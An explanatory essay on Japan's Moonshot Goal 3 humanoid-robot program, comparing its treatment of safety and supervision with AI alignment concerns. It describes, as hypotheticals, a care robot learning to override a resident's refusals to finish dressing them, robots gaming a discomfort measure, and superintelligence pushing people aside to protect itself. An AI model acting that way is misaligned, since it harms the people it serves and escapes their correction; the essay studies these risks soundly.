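# Japan's Moonshot Program: human–AI coexistence and AI risk

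## What is the Moonshot Program, and what does it mean by robots that coexist with people?

Through its Moonshot Research and Development Program, the Japanese government sets a small number of long-range goals, most of them for 2050, and pays researchers to work towards them. Goal 3 is about robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people in homes, hospitals and laboratories, on building sites, and on the Moon. AI safety researchers also study machines that learn and act without instruction, but as a possible source of harm.

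### Who decides, pays and runs the program

Expert members of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, proposed the program in June 2018. Its aim was to make Japan a globally respected scientific power again, according to the news account *ムーンショット型研究開発６目標決定 ヒトと同等の能力持つロボットなど* (2020). An expert council listed 25 example goals, working groups at an international symposium in December 2019 reworked them, and CSTI settled on six on 23 January 2020. The government planned to spend a little over 100 billion yen on the program over five years, according to Jiji Press' *政府、2050年までにAIロボ開発 「ムーンショット目標」を選定* (2020). *ムーンショット型研究開発制度について* (2020), the Cabinet Office's outline of the program, lists other goals, including very early prediction of disease and a fault-tolerant quantum computer, under the motto "Moonshot for Human Well-being".

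The Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の運用・評価指針* (2020) sets out the program's rules. CSTI decides the goals and may change them later. A ministry then writes a research concept for each goal, with targets and fields of research. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) issued the concept for Goal 3 in February 2020, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) manages the goal. JST appoints a program director, who designs and supervises a portfolio of projects, and it selects project managers through open calls in consultation with the director. A fund at JST supports the research for up to ten years. The rules encourage risk-taking. A director should mix high-risk projects with safer ones, move money to projects that are going well, and stop those that show no prospect of results. In the fifth year, CSTI decides whether the research continues.

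Goal 3 passed that review on 28 November 2025. CSTI kept the title and the 2050 targets, replaced the interim targets for 2030, and focused the research on the general-purpose autonomous humanoid, a human-shaped robot able to do essentially any task a person can. Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo replaced the roboticist Toshio Fukuda as director of Goal 3. In May, JST (2026) announced 14 new project managers, chosen from 53 applicants. *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (Kuniyoshi, 2026) lists budgets of 3 billion yen over five years for each of three large "integrated" projects, 1 billion for each of four specialised ones, and 100 million over three years for each of seven small exploratory ones. The total is about 13.7 billion yen before overheads.

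### The 2050 targets and the reason for them

MEXT also put out a provisional English version of its concept, MEXT's *R&D concept of “Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn”* (2020). The targets for 2050 are:

- robots that people feel comfortable with, whose bodies are at least as capable as a human's, and which "grow in harmony with human life";
- a robotic system that thinks and acts by itself in the natural sciences and aims to discover important principles and solutions;
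- robots that judge and act by themselves in places where people can hardly work, such as space, disaster sites and the deep sea.

The last of these also covers ordinary workplaces in construction, farming, forestry and fishing that will run short of staff. MEXT also wants the other robots to use the AI from the discovery work, so a household companion may run on software derived from that of an automated scientist.

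The fullest account of what it would mean for a robot to learn and act by itself is in *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019), the Moonshot International Symposium report in which a working group proposed the goal. The group wrote that robots of the time acted only on commands, and that the robot of 2050 would act without them. Its sensors would feed an AI system, which would extract emotion, attention and empathy from the data and store what it learned as memory. The AI would use that memory to predict the situation, decide what to do and send movement commands to the body. The result of the movement would go back into memory, and the process would repeat.

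The main reason given is demographic. The group expected Japan's population to fall to 101.92 million by 2050, with 38.41 million people, or 37.7 per cent, aged 65 or over. It mistakenly gave that percentage as the current share. The working-age population would shrink by about 30 per cent, from 75.06 million to 52.75 million, so fewer workers would have to look after more old people. The group also cited an estimate that half the children born in Japan in 2007 will live to 107.

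Demography explains the care and farm robots, but it explains much less about the robot scientist or the robot on the Moon, which the group justified separately as opening new frontiers for humanity. The group started from four of the 25 example goals: full automation of farming, forestry and fisheries, full automation of construction, an AI system capable of Nobel-level discoveries, and space robotics with satellite constellations. None of the four involves a robot in the home. The group added the companion robot, which now dominates the public picture of Goal 3, during its own discussions.

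The group also argued on technical grounds that work on AI able to learn and evolve by itself, as humans do, would "soon stall", and it wanted AI and robots to develop together instead. That forecast has proved poor. By the 2025 review, CSTI was noting that developers, mainly in the United States and China, had begun connecting generative AI to humanoid bodies, and that the situation had changed greatly since it set the goal.

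### Two titles, and two senses of co-evolution

MEXT's *「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習･行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」研究開発構想* (2020) opens with the goal's full Japanese title, which translates literally as "by 2050, through the co-evolution of AI and robots, realise robots that learn and act by themselves and coexist with people". The official English title in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* matches this only in part.

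| Japanese title, literally | Official English title |
|---|---|
| through the co-evolution of AI and robots | no counterpart |
| learn and act by themselves | "autonomously learn" |
| no counterpart | "adapt to their environment" |
| no counterpart | "evolve in intelligence" |
| coexist with people | "act alongside human beings" |

The Japanese word for coexistence, *kyōsei*, joins the characters for "together" and "live", and biologists use it for symbiosis. It implies a much closer relationship than acting alongside someone, which even two strangers on an assembly line can do.

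The titles differ more on evolution. In the Japanese title, co-evolution is the method by which AI and robotics develop through each other, presumably with engineers doing the developing. The English title leaves out this method and describes the robot itself as evolving. An English reader with some interest in AI risk will immediately think of a system that improves its own intelligence, an idea the Japanese title suggests less directly.

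The English title probably comes from the working group's proposal rather than from a careless translation of the Japanese. A month before CSTI adopted the goal, the group had proposed, in English, a robot that would "evolve itself in intelligence". The group meant the phrase, since it listed self-repair, self-organisation and self-evolution among the functions it wanted the robot to have.

MEXT's concept does not define *kyōsei*. The closest thing to a criterion is in the Japanese text of the companion target, which says people should feel no *iwakan* (a sense that something is off) about the robot. Fukuda came nearer to a definition in an interview, JST's *AI robots becoming partners that support life* (2022). He recalled experiments some 30 years earlier in which a robot with limbs moved obstacles out of the way to make a shorter path instead of steering around them. He reasoned that whatever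 obstructs a robot probably obstructs people too, so both benefit when the robot clears it. For Fukuda, coexistence means that robots and humans "learn from and have a relationship with each other".

Fukuda was less consistent about co-evolution. In JST's *Moonshot Goal 3*, he formally defined it narrowly, as AI technology and robot technology that "cooperate to improve their own performance". But in his slides, *ムーンショット目標３「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習･行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, he drew it as an interaction between a person, the environment and an AI robot that raises their structure of knowledge to a higher level. The working group had also included people in 2019, when it applied the phrase "co-evolution AI robot and human" to robots that support individuals while learning from the experience. JST headed its illustrated guide to 2050 with "Co-evolution of human, AI and robot technology". It also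 funded a project called "Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers", in which robots would run experiments and deal with scientists as peers.

In this wider sense, people change as well as machines. Some projects from Fukuda's time give an idea of how, though their summaries do not use the word. One team planned robots that would identify a user's personal values and encourage actions in line with them. Another planned an "awareness AI" that would help people decide what they want to do through "appropriate stimulation of our unconscious thought processes". In Kento Kawaharazuka's project at the University of Tokyo, which began in 2026, skills pass from people to robots, between robots, and from robots back to people. Learning a skill from a robot is the mildest of these three ways of changing people, because the person at least knows they are being taught.

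### Life with a partner robot

JST's *Vision of Society in 2050* describes a society in which each person owns a partner AI robot, much as people own smartphones now. The robot would grow up with its owner and stay until the owner's death. It would watch over children, help with study and work, do housework, monitor its owner's health and provide nursing care. Other robots would work beside people in hospitals and police stations, do dangerous jobs on construction and disaster sites, and join scientists in research.

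The working group envisioned an even closer relationship between people and robots. Its milestone for 2040 was a robot that people can trust, followed in 2050 by a partner robot as "a true member of the family", for which it coined the word "famirobo". Care robots would work unattended in private homes and manage even level 5 care, the heaviest category in Japan's long-term care insurance. The lifelong partner robot would raise its owner's standard of living "by sharing personal data", but the group did not specify who would receive the data.

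In his message as program director, Kuniyoshi instead emphasizes humanoids as infrastructure, present everywhere and ready to be redeployed in emergencies or labor shortages. They harvest at dawn and do night rounds in hospitals. The program still includes the family robot, though. Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University leads one of the three large projects, whose Japanese title describes one robot per person, close by for life. Its 2030 milestone gives a sense of how much work remains. The robot should be able to change an incontinence pad, which involves turning, cleaning and dressing the patient.

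One machine can't easily be both a robot that belongs to one person from cradle to grave and a robot that someone can reassign in an emergency. It is unclear from either description whose wishes come first when they conflict.

### Goal 1, and three terms from AI safety research

Goal 1 of the same program differs from Goal 3 in that a person remains the operator. *The Ishiguro Project*, a page by ATR, one of the research institutes involved, describes Goal 1's aim as freeing people from the constraints of body, brain, space and time. It would do this through "cybernetic avatars", robots or on-screen figures that someone controls from a distance, so that a person who cannot leave home could still hold a job elsewhere. Under the original plan, several people would jointly run many avatars and robots on large, complex tasks. The difference between the two goals is not absolute, however. ATR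 is working on ways for a single operator to control several avatars with the help of a large language model, and because nobody can steer several bodies at every moment, the software must make some of the decisions. In July 2026 Kuniyoshi also raised the possibility of operating Goal 3's humanoids remotely through Goal 1's avatar platform.

Three terms from AI safety research become useful when no operator is present. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of the developer, the user or a whole society. The narrower sense is enough here, in which the system pursues what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way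 to regain it. Human oversight is people's ability to watch, correct and stop an AI system, which is close to what the report defines as "control". In a strict form, a person approves each action before the system carries it out. A partner robot might be aligned with its owner, doing exactly what the owner wants, and still lack human oversight because no one can switch it off.

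## Where does safety appear in the goal's texts, from 2019 to 2026?

The working group that proposed Goal 3 in December 2019 stressed, in its report for the Moonshot International Symposium, that robots need a way to stop safely when parts break or malfunction, so that nobody gets hurt. It also wanted double and triple safety measures at every level, from the service that a robot belongs to down to its modules, components and materials. This approach, familiar from the engineering of lifts and industrial presses, deals with machines that break.

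The group discussed faulty learning separately, under ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), where Japanese research programs place most questions of societal risk. It warned that a contaminated learning environment, hacking or viruses could make a robot "antisocial". In a list of technologies to develop, it added that attackers might hijack a robot's operations, and called for an unspecified function to counter this. Its only specific remedy was tamper resistance, which it defined as making the robot's software, hardware and stored data hard to analyse. This keeps attackers out, but it could also hinder an accident investigator trying to learn why a robot misbehaved. The group also wanted explainable AI by about 2030, but did not discuss how to combine it with tamper resistance.

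In each of these cases, the problem comes from outside. The contaminated learning environment is the broadest, since it could include a household where the robot merely picks up bad habits. But the group did not write about a robot that has good data and intact parts and still learns to pursue something its owner doesn't want. The closest it came was an entry in the list for 2050, "AI with ethics like human", but it did not say whose ethics or how to test for them. The group also did not mention a way for a person to trigger a stop.

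One reason for the brevity may be that the symposium's organisers assigned ELSI to a separate working group. According to JST's *Summary of the WG session* (2019), speakers there covered topics including European research policy, regulatory science and molecular robotics.

The robotics group saw human supervision as temporary from the beginning, and set out a timetable for it. By 2030, robots would work unattended under human supervision in limited circumstances. By 2040, they would work unattended in certain circumstances, though people would still monitor them on jobs that need human experience, such as civil engineering. By 2050, they would work by themselves around the clock in open, real environments.

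### One sentence in 2020

Two months later MEXT turned the proposal into a research concept. It kept the targets but left out the safe stop, the layers of protection and the antisocial robot. The word "safety" does not occur in the text of MEXT's English version. The only related passage left is one sentence on ELSI, in which MEXT undertook to consider a system that would let researchers from various fields work on these questions. Its stated reason was to introduce research results smoothly into society.

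Two of the 2030 targets had some bearing on safety. One was for robots that over 90% of people would feel comfortable with, though comfort is at best an indirect sign of safety. The other was for robots that "operate unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances". MEXT's Japanese text has "autonomously" instead of "unattended", which makes better sense because a supervised robot is not unattended. MEXT gave outer space and disaster sites as examples. It attached no such condition to the companion robot, which would be used in people's homes.

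More work on ELSI followed outside the goal's official texts. In fiscal 2021 JST issued a primer on the subject for natural scientists, including Moonshot researchers. Fukuda, while still director, set up an ELSI study group. By March 2025 the group had brought in four outside experts, met each project twice and written an internal report, according to JST's *令和 6 年度プログラム自己評価（年次評価）について（目標 3）* (2025). In the same self-evaluation, Fukuda proposed research aims for the program's second half, including a robot that by 2030, at least under limited conditions, can judge whether actions and situations are good or bad and has a "moral sense". The working group had deferred human-like ethics until 2050.

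### The 2025 revision

In November 2025 CSTI replaced all three 2030 targets. It printed the old and new versions side by side in the draft of its five-year review.

| 2030 targets set in 2020 | 2030 targets set in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Robots that act with people under certain rules and that over 90% of people feel comfortable with | Deleted |
| Robots that automatically look for scientific principles and solutions to specific problems | Deleted |
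| Robots that operate autonomously in specific situations under human supervision (*kantoku*) | Deleted |
| No counterpart | A prototype general-purpose autonomous humanoid that completes a series of tasks at a specific site with human support (*shien*), adapts to changes without seeming off in practical use, and could attract private investment |
| No counterpart | The foundations of the components needed for a humanoid that can handle any situation |

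The new text keeps the term *iwakan* (the sense that something is off) from the comfort target, using it to describe how the robot adapts to changes. But it drops the 90% threshold, which was the only number in the 2030 targets.

The other change in wording matters more for human oversight. *Kantoku* (supervision) implies authority, and is also the word for a film director, baseball manager or construction foreman. *Shien* means help or support, and is the program's usual word for what robots will do for old people. Someone who supports a robot may not have a supervisor's authority to overrule it.

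Since the revision, CSTI no longer makes supervision a condition of any 2030 target, but that doesn't prove it wants robots to work without supervision. A person who helps a robot can also watch it and step in, and Goal 3's ELSI study group, writing in the same month, used *shien* for outside support "such as partial remote operation". The old condition applied only to robots for places where people can hardly work. The new condition, help from a person, applies to factories, hospitals, care facilities, homes, laboratories and disaster sites, so CSTI now expects a person to be involved in settings where it previously hadn't mentioned one. The 2050 targets never included supervision.

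CSTI did not explain the change of wording. It justified the revision as a whole by citing American and Chinese progress with humanoids, labour shortages, a potentially huge market and surroundings built for the human body. It attached nine conditions to the program's continuation. One was a plan to work with Goal 1 on basic technology, international standards and ELSI, and none concerned supervision. Under the new target, evaluators in 2030 could pass a robot that needs a person's help but that nobody has the power to overrule, which the old target would not have allowed.

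By contrast, MEXT gave safety slightly more attention in its revised research concept. In the September 2025 draft, it called for a robot body with a safe and efficient structure, and for intelligence that takes ethics into account when choosing how to behave. Neither was in the 2020 concept. MEXT also kept the old sentence about considering a system for ELSI, although an ELSI study group had been meeting since the previous fiscal year.

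In the draft, MEXT divided the necessary technology into "AI Control", "Actuation" and "Sensing". "AI Control" meant the AI's control of the robot, though a reader who knows AI safety research could take it to mean people's control of the AI. It covered machine learning and related methods that imitate human perception and cognition. MEXT wanted to add cognitive science and neuroscience so that robots make better decisions and fit into society.

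The call for proposals was more demanding about ELSI than the concept was. In *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, Kuniyoshi required the large integrated projects to address it, but not the specialised or exploratory ones. He also hoped better body design would help ensure safety. His example was passive walking, in which a machine with no electronic controller walks stably on two legs through the physics of its body alone.

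Kuniyoshi illustrated the level he expected by 2030 with a robot that helps someone get dressed. It fetches the clothes, unbuttons them, helps the person into them and does up the buttons. Applicants had to say which disturbances their robot would cope with, and he suggested clothes in the wrong place, a button that comes undone and a sleeve that is inside out. He assumed the robot would interact appropriately with the person, but his list of disturbances covers only problems with the clothes and leaves out a person who changes their mind halfway through and wants the robot to stop.

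### What the ELSI study group wrote about control

People in the program had considered losing control of a robot, though the goal texts alone might not show it. In November 2025 the study group completed a public version of its report, JST's *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025) (roughly, "Goal 3: sorting out the ELSI issues"). Toshio Tomoeda, a sociologist, led the group, which included several law professors. The report is mainly about liability, meaning who should answer for an accident that an autonomous robot causes. It also covers personal data, space law and public acceptance.

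The group expected conditionally autonomous robots in 2030 and fully autonomous ones in 2050. It compared the 2030 robots to something kept inside a fence and the 2050 robots to something released into the wild. The 2050 robots might choose among options that nobody had limited beforehand, so they would need safety mechanisms for unforeseen events, along with insurance, contracts and social consensus.

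The group doubted that such robots would set their own goals, since a person would normally set the goal first. But it acknowledged that a robot might one day generate its own purposes. In that case, it wrote, the existential risk that Elon Musk and others talk about could arise, and ELSI work would have to take it into account.

In its most relevant argument, JST's study group described a misaligned robot, though it didn't use that term. Such a robot needs no purposes of its own, because it pursues a goal a person gave it, but by means nobody wanted. The person also gives it some freedom in how to reach the goal. As the AI improves, this freedom grows, and the robot may come to rebuild its own functions, write its own programs or alter its body with materials it finds. Some of the ways it could then reach the goal may harm people. The group thought the debate would eventually be about how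 to constrain the robot's freedom. It added that the same problem arises with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and that roboticists would probably adopt whatever AI researchers worked out.

The group also noticed a problem with making robots obey rules. A self-driving car that keeps strictly to the speed limit may cause jams or collisions when all the human drivers around it are speeding. One solution is to let robots interpret rules flexibly, as people do, but then they no longer follow their instructions faithfully and become harder to predict. Another is to rewrite the law so precisely that literal obedience does no harm, an enormous task. A third is to give robots separate rules and oblige people to make allowances for them. The group did not choose between these solutions.

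The group thought a robot that broke down or ran out of control on the Moon would be unlikely to kill anyone directly, but if it damaged a shared base, it could conceivably affect the life support of the people inside.

The report discusses autonomy and, in substance, loss of control, but not how a person would stop a robot. It mentions safety mechanisms for 2050 without describing them. When the group raised a possible harm, it usually went on to ask who would be responsible. It also stated that it was not writing guidelines, so no project has to follow its conclusions. An internal version of the report existed months before CSTI changed the targets, but neither CSTI's review nor Kuniyoshi's call for proposals referred to it. Kuniyoshi's July 2026 slides mention the report only in a comment by outside reviewers, who praised its publication and hoped it would help similar robot research.

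### The 2026 projects

In one of the 14 new projects, Kenjiro Tadakuma of the University of Osaka is developing robot hands and arms that can hardly exert dangerous force, a principle he calls "Embodied Safety". Robots usually depend on sensors and stop functions to prevent accidents, but both can fail, so Tadakuma wants to build the protection into the mechanism. The robot limbs will have fewer motors than joints, with mechanical links that make the joints move together. They should yield when pushed sideways while still holding up a load. By 2028, he plans to demonstrate the principle in a hand that uses magnetic springs and can switch between soft and stiff.

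This design is attractive because the limb should stay gentle whatever makes the software go wrong, whether a bug, a hacker, a mistake during learning or a wrongly learned goal. This is physical safety in the strict sense and covers only harm by force, so a robot with gentle hands can still harm someone by giving them the wrong pills.

Jun Morimoto of Kyoto University is developing a humanoid that will gradually add to its abilities by choosing what to try next and learning from the result, so that nobody has to teach it each movement. One part of the system will interpret the surroundings and select an action, and another will move the body. By 2030 Morimoto aims to achieve a "growth cycle" in which the robot uses past experience to acquire new movements. The tests include taking objects apart and skateboarding. Neither Kuniyoshi's slides nor JST's English summary includes any limit on what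 the robot may try. A one-paragraph summary might well omit such limits, so their absence is weak evidence about the laboratory's actual precautions.

Morimoto's project has a much larger budget than Tadakuma's because it is specialised and Tadakuma's is exploratory, not because of a judgement about the value of safety. Other exploratory projects also deal with physical contact. Yoshinobu Kawahara is studying movements that stay stable after an unexpected collision, and Chihiro Nakagawa will use virtual reality to find out when people feel frightened or obstructed by a robot passing them in public.

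CSTI had asked for benchmarks that would allow comparison with other countries, and Kuniyoshi set two:

- One robot must complete a job while coping with changes in its surroundings, disturbances and human instructions, for example in care work or moving house.
- A robot must explore unfamiliar surroundings and objects by force and touch, and then complete work that is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, for example in factory inspection or farming.

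Neither measures safety. The human instructions in the first could include an instruction to stop, but Kuniyoshi scores the robot on whether it finishes the job.

He also set technical levels for 2028 and 2030. By 2028, the program should have prototypes of the basic technology and complete at least one task that earlier robots could not, despite some disturbance. By 2030, a prototype humanoid should carry out tasks from at least two kinds of workplace with human support, even when items are missing or out of place. The 2030 level also includes the basic technology for a theory of safe cooperation between people and robots, which goes beyond anything in CSTI's new targets. He offered less on ELSI: his reply to CSTI's condition about Goal 1 suggested remote operation and promised further talks on standards and other matters, but did not name ELSI.

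The slides also present safety as a commercial advantage. They contrast the national strategies of American simulation and Chinese mass production with Goal 3, which would compete on good data from real workplaces and on safety and reliability. A separate survey of the advantages of humanoids mentions sensors that slow or stop the robot when a person approaches or touches it. This is a second kind of automatic stop, after the 2019 group's stop for broken parts, but the slides still don't mention a stop at a person's command.

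If more money becomes available, Kuniyoshi would like to add several research topics, two of which bear directly on control. The first is the safety and trustworthiness of the whole system, which he describes as the robot's ability to learn from people, communicate with them and behave accordingly. Trust would therefore depend on the robot's own skills rather than on people's ability to check it. The second is the ability to judge and act autonomously when communications fail. There is a good case for this in a collapsed building or on the Moon, where a robot that stops may do more harm than one that carries on. But a lost connection also cuts off anyone supervising or helping remotely, and Kuniyoshi has not yet specified what the robot should not do until they are back.

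## How does coexistence differ from the concerns of alignment research?

Writers on Goal 3 mostly ask whether people and robots can live together comfortably and without injury. Alignment researchers fear that people may be unable to correct a capable machine when it goes wrong, and a rescue robot that has lost its connection is an extreme case of this. The two groups differ over what counts as failure, where danger starts, whether self-improvement is desirable and what people should do.

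### Four differences

In the texts on Goal 3, a robot fails when it hurts someone, makes them uneasy or leaves a job unfinished. Alignment researchers worry more about a robot that works well but has the wrong aim. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and the law, distinguishes this problem of a system's intentions from the problem of control, which is whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves. A clumsy robot with the wrong aim is mostly a nuisance. Kuniyoshi's benchmarks measure how well a robot copes with obstacles. The wrong aim matters more as that ability improves, because the obstacles may include people's objections.

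The 2019 working group considered dangers from broken parts, hackers and contaminated learning environments. Alignment researchers think ordinary training can also make a system dangerous. Developers train a modern AI system by showing it examples or rewarding it for good results, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Training strengthens whatever inside the system led to those results. If two different aims would produce the same behaviour during training, developers can't tell from the behaviour which one the system has learned until it faces a situation that training didn't include.

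The working group also wanted its robot to evolve by itself. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, thinks one kind of self-improvement could lead to catastrophe. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, by the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, he argued in July 2025 that AI which develops better AI has made superintelligence (AI more intelligent than people) unavoidable. People would find it hard to control, and it might push them aside to protect itself. A humanoid that teaches itself to skateboard is far from designing its successor. But any robot that keeps learning after delivery poses a smaller version of the problem, because after a year of use it is no longer quite the robot that inspectors approved.

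Goal 3's planners expect people to live with robots, teach them and, in 2030, help them through a job. Alignment researchers want people to keep the power to correct or stop a system, whatever it has learned. The same person could fill both roles, and the difference shows only when the person and the robot disagree.

### A robot that dresses someone

The dressing robot in Kuniyoshi's 2025 call for proposals gives a simple example of such a disagreement. Applicants had to specify the conditions under which their robot could do the job and the disturbances it could withstand. Kuniyoshi included the wearer's posture among the conditions, along with the type of clothes and how they lie folded in the drawer. He defined disturbances as unexpected events with external causes, and wanted to know how far the robot could still achieve its goal despite them.

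A wearer's refusal doesn't fit well as either a condition, like posture, or a disturbance. If an engineer treats it as a disturbance, a robot that dresses the person anyway has performed well. Kuniyoshi presumably didn't intend that, since he wanted the robot to understand the meaning of "dressing", which a sensible engineer could take to include consent. But he asked applicants to demonstrate that their robots could finish dressing someone without also asking them to show that the robots could stop.

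Many failures would show up in a test of how comfortable people are with the robot, or would do little harm if the robot had gentle limbs like those in Tadakuma's "Embodied Safety" project. Failures caused by the robot's aims are harder to detect.

| What goes wrong | Would a comfort test catch it? | Would gentle limbs prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pulls too hard on a stiff shoulder | Yes, if it happens during the test | Largely |
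| The robot looms over the wearer | Yes | No, since the harm is fright |
| A hacker takes over the robot | Only if the attack happens during the test | Only harm by force |
| The robot chooses thin clothes on a freezing day | Perhaps not, if the room is warm | No |
| The wearer refuses and the robot gently carries on | Only if testers include refusals and the wearer shows distress | No |
| After delivery, the robot learns to ignore refusals | No, because the test is over | No |

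The last failure could happen without a fault or an attack, and without ill will or a long-term plan on the robot's part. Suppose developers reward a robot for fastening the last button. Almost everyone in training wants help with dressing, so a robot that aims to help willing people behaves the same way there as one that simply aims to fasten buttons. The robot then goes to a nursing home. One morning a resident with dementia says no, and the robot stops, so the job counts as unfinished. The next day it talks soothingly and keeps going, the resident falls silent, and the robot finishes. Kuniyoshi wants robots to learn on the spot from their own trial and error, and this one has learned that soothing talk gets the buttons fastened. A month later it routinely overrides quiet refusals, gently enough that it leaves no bruises.

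An engineer could make this less likely by fixing the robot's response to a refusal so that learning can't change it, and by counting a job that the robot rightly abandons as a success. Someone would still have to decide what the robot should do when a resident in soiled clothes refuses to change, which human carers find hard too. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles for humanoids, recommends standards based on human-centred benchmarks instead of task completion rates. Its definition of safety also includes psychological harm and the erosion of trust. Such standards would give testers good reason to include a refusal, though they would still see only how the robot behaves during the test.

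### What a comfort test measures

How people feel about a robot depends partly on things unrelated to its aims. According to a survey in Kuniyoshi's July 2026 slides, a rounded robot of roughly human size reassures its users. If engineers give two robots with different aims the same rounded shell, people will feel the same about both until the robots behave differently. Conversely, a robot that keeps reminding its owner to take an unpleasant medicine may score badly on comfort while doing exactly what the owner asked.

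Natsue Yoshimura of the Institute of Science Tokyo is trying to measure discomfort more objectively. According to JST's program page, her Goal 3 project will record biological signals from humans and other primates to find physiological markers of discomfort. A robot could then infer how fast and how forcefully to move when it helps someone. She aims to have a method for detecting comfortable force by 2028.

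These markers could reveal distress in a person who can't speak, which no questionnaire would do, but they would be riskier as a training target. If engineers rewarded a robot for keeping the markers low, it could succeed by being gentler or by asking first, but also by wearing people down until their bodies stopped reacting. AI developers know well that a system rewarded for a measurement may learn to improve the measurement without improving what it stands for. Yoshimura proposes the markers as a guide to speed and force, and they seem well suited to that.

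### The case for Goal 3's approach

A roboticist could fairly reply that the nearest danger is much simpler. A humanoid that falls on a frail person can kill them, whatever its aims. Work on safe contact deals with that danger, and it also limits the damage that a robot with bad aims could do by force. A humanoid is also in one place at a time, needs charging and can't copy its body over the internet. The market survey in Kuniyoshi's slides found no humanoids shipped in 2025 for homes, care, farming, construction or disaster sites. Manufacturers shipped 1,656 for factories, 1,962 as guides and 6,624 for entertainment.

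Goal 3 overlaps with alignment research because its researchers also study human values. One of the three main research tasks in Kuniyoshi's slides is intelligence that continually learns people's feelings and preferences and considers ethics when it acts. Some alignment researchers have a similar aim. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because it can learn about their preferences from that decision. A dressing robot built on this principle would treat "no" as evidence that it had misjudged the task.

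But a machine can understand people's values without acting on them, just as a fraudster can understand a victim. Mihoko Otake of the research institute RIKEN, who led the earlier Goal 3 project on users' personal values, planned to have robots influence people by telling them stories. Her purpose was benign, but a robot with those skills would also be good at persuading people to do things they are reluctant to do. Kuniyoshi lists more ambitious work on intelligence attuned to people's values among the things he would add with more funding.

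The argument from physical limits also weakens as Goal 3 succeeds. By 2050, Kuniyoshi aims to achieve what he calls "True General-purpose Autonomy", in which a robot doesn't need retraining whenever the task changes. He expects one humanoid to work in many different sectors. Engineers can't list the hazards of a machine with a person's whole range of abilities as they can for one that only fastens buttons. Such a robot could also use a telephone or a computer, so it could affect things beyond its physical reach. And if robots pass skills to one another, as Kawaharazuka intends, bad behavior learned in one home could spread to robots in others.

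In 2019, the working group predicted that self-learning AI would "soon stall", which may help explain why it worried so little about software on its own. The group wrote in its report for the Moonshot International Symposium that AI had not reached human levels of understanding, and that people still had to collect suitable data and put it into a form AI could use. It expected joint work on AI and robots to take longer than work on AI alone, because experiments with moving bodies are slow, so it wanted to start immediately.

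If the forecast had been right, the most capable AI would probably have developed inside robots, only as fast as physical experiments allowed. Instead, developers made rapid progress with systems that learn mainly from text and images, and roboticists now borrow from them. Sho Sakaino of the University of Tsukuba is combining precise force control with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Ogata's care robot will use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular jobs. Any unwanted aims that such a model acquires in training could carry over to Goal 3's robots along with its abilities.

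### Is the difference cultural?

The working group gave a cultural reason for Japan's interest in humanoids, without citing a source. It wrote that researchers in Europe and the United States had done little work on humanoid bodies because people there tend to find humanoids distasteful, and that Asians feel this much less. The claim no longer explains research effort well, since CSTI justified its own turn to humanoids in 2025 partly by the progress of American companies.

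Others trace the difference to religion and popular culture. At the July 2025 event where Yamakawa spoke, Hitoshi Matsubara, known for his work on shogi (Japanese chess) AI, said that *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's story of a robot boy, had shaped his idea of AI since childhood. He suggested that people in Christian cultures find an equal relationship with AI hard to accept because they see humans as rulers of the world. One proposal at the event was to model a society of many different AIs on Shinto's "eight million gods".

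*Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, written by the organisers of the first such conference in 2023, offers a stronger version, suggesting that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that superintelligence will be conscious and aligned by default. The organisers' own results point to a simpler explanation, that few people in Japan had heard the arguments. The conference had 65 participants, 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before, and most respondents described urgency and concern. A two-day conference is unlikely to undo a deep religious conviction, although the participants had chosen to attend and so may have been unusually open to persuasion.

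Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes across countries in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007). They asked 467 people in seven countries 14 questions about negative attitudes to robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The researchers recruited about half the participants through online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the others at universities, so the results don't represent whole populations. The results also predate today's humanoid robots, but they are still better evidence than an unsourced remark about distaste.

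Research by two anthropologists casts doubt on the stereotype that the Japanese have a natural affinity with robots. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), Jennifer Robertson connects official enthusiasm for household robots with conservative politics, in which robots are meant to help preserve the traditional family and reduce the need for immigration. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), James Wright watched staff try out care robots in a Japanese nursing home. The robots tended to create extra work, and the staff stopped using some of them.

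Koichi Takahashi wrote in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024) that debate in Japan had concentrated on immediate risks such as bias, privacy and copyright, with relatively little attention to long-term ones, while independent AI safety organisations were multiplying in the United States, Britain and Canada. This institutional difference would explain, without any appeal to Shinto, why so few Japanese researchers worked on alignment.

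### Alignment researchers in Japan

Takahashi chairs the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese non-profit. By mid-2024 it had about 100 active members in its online workspace, ran study groups, and was about to launch what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Takahashi describes both a narrow sense of alignment and a broader one that includes controlling more capable AI and achieving a harmonious society of people and AI systems. The broader sense covers much of what Goal 3's planners mean by coexistence, but it also includes control.

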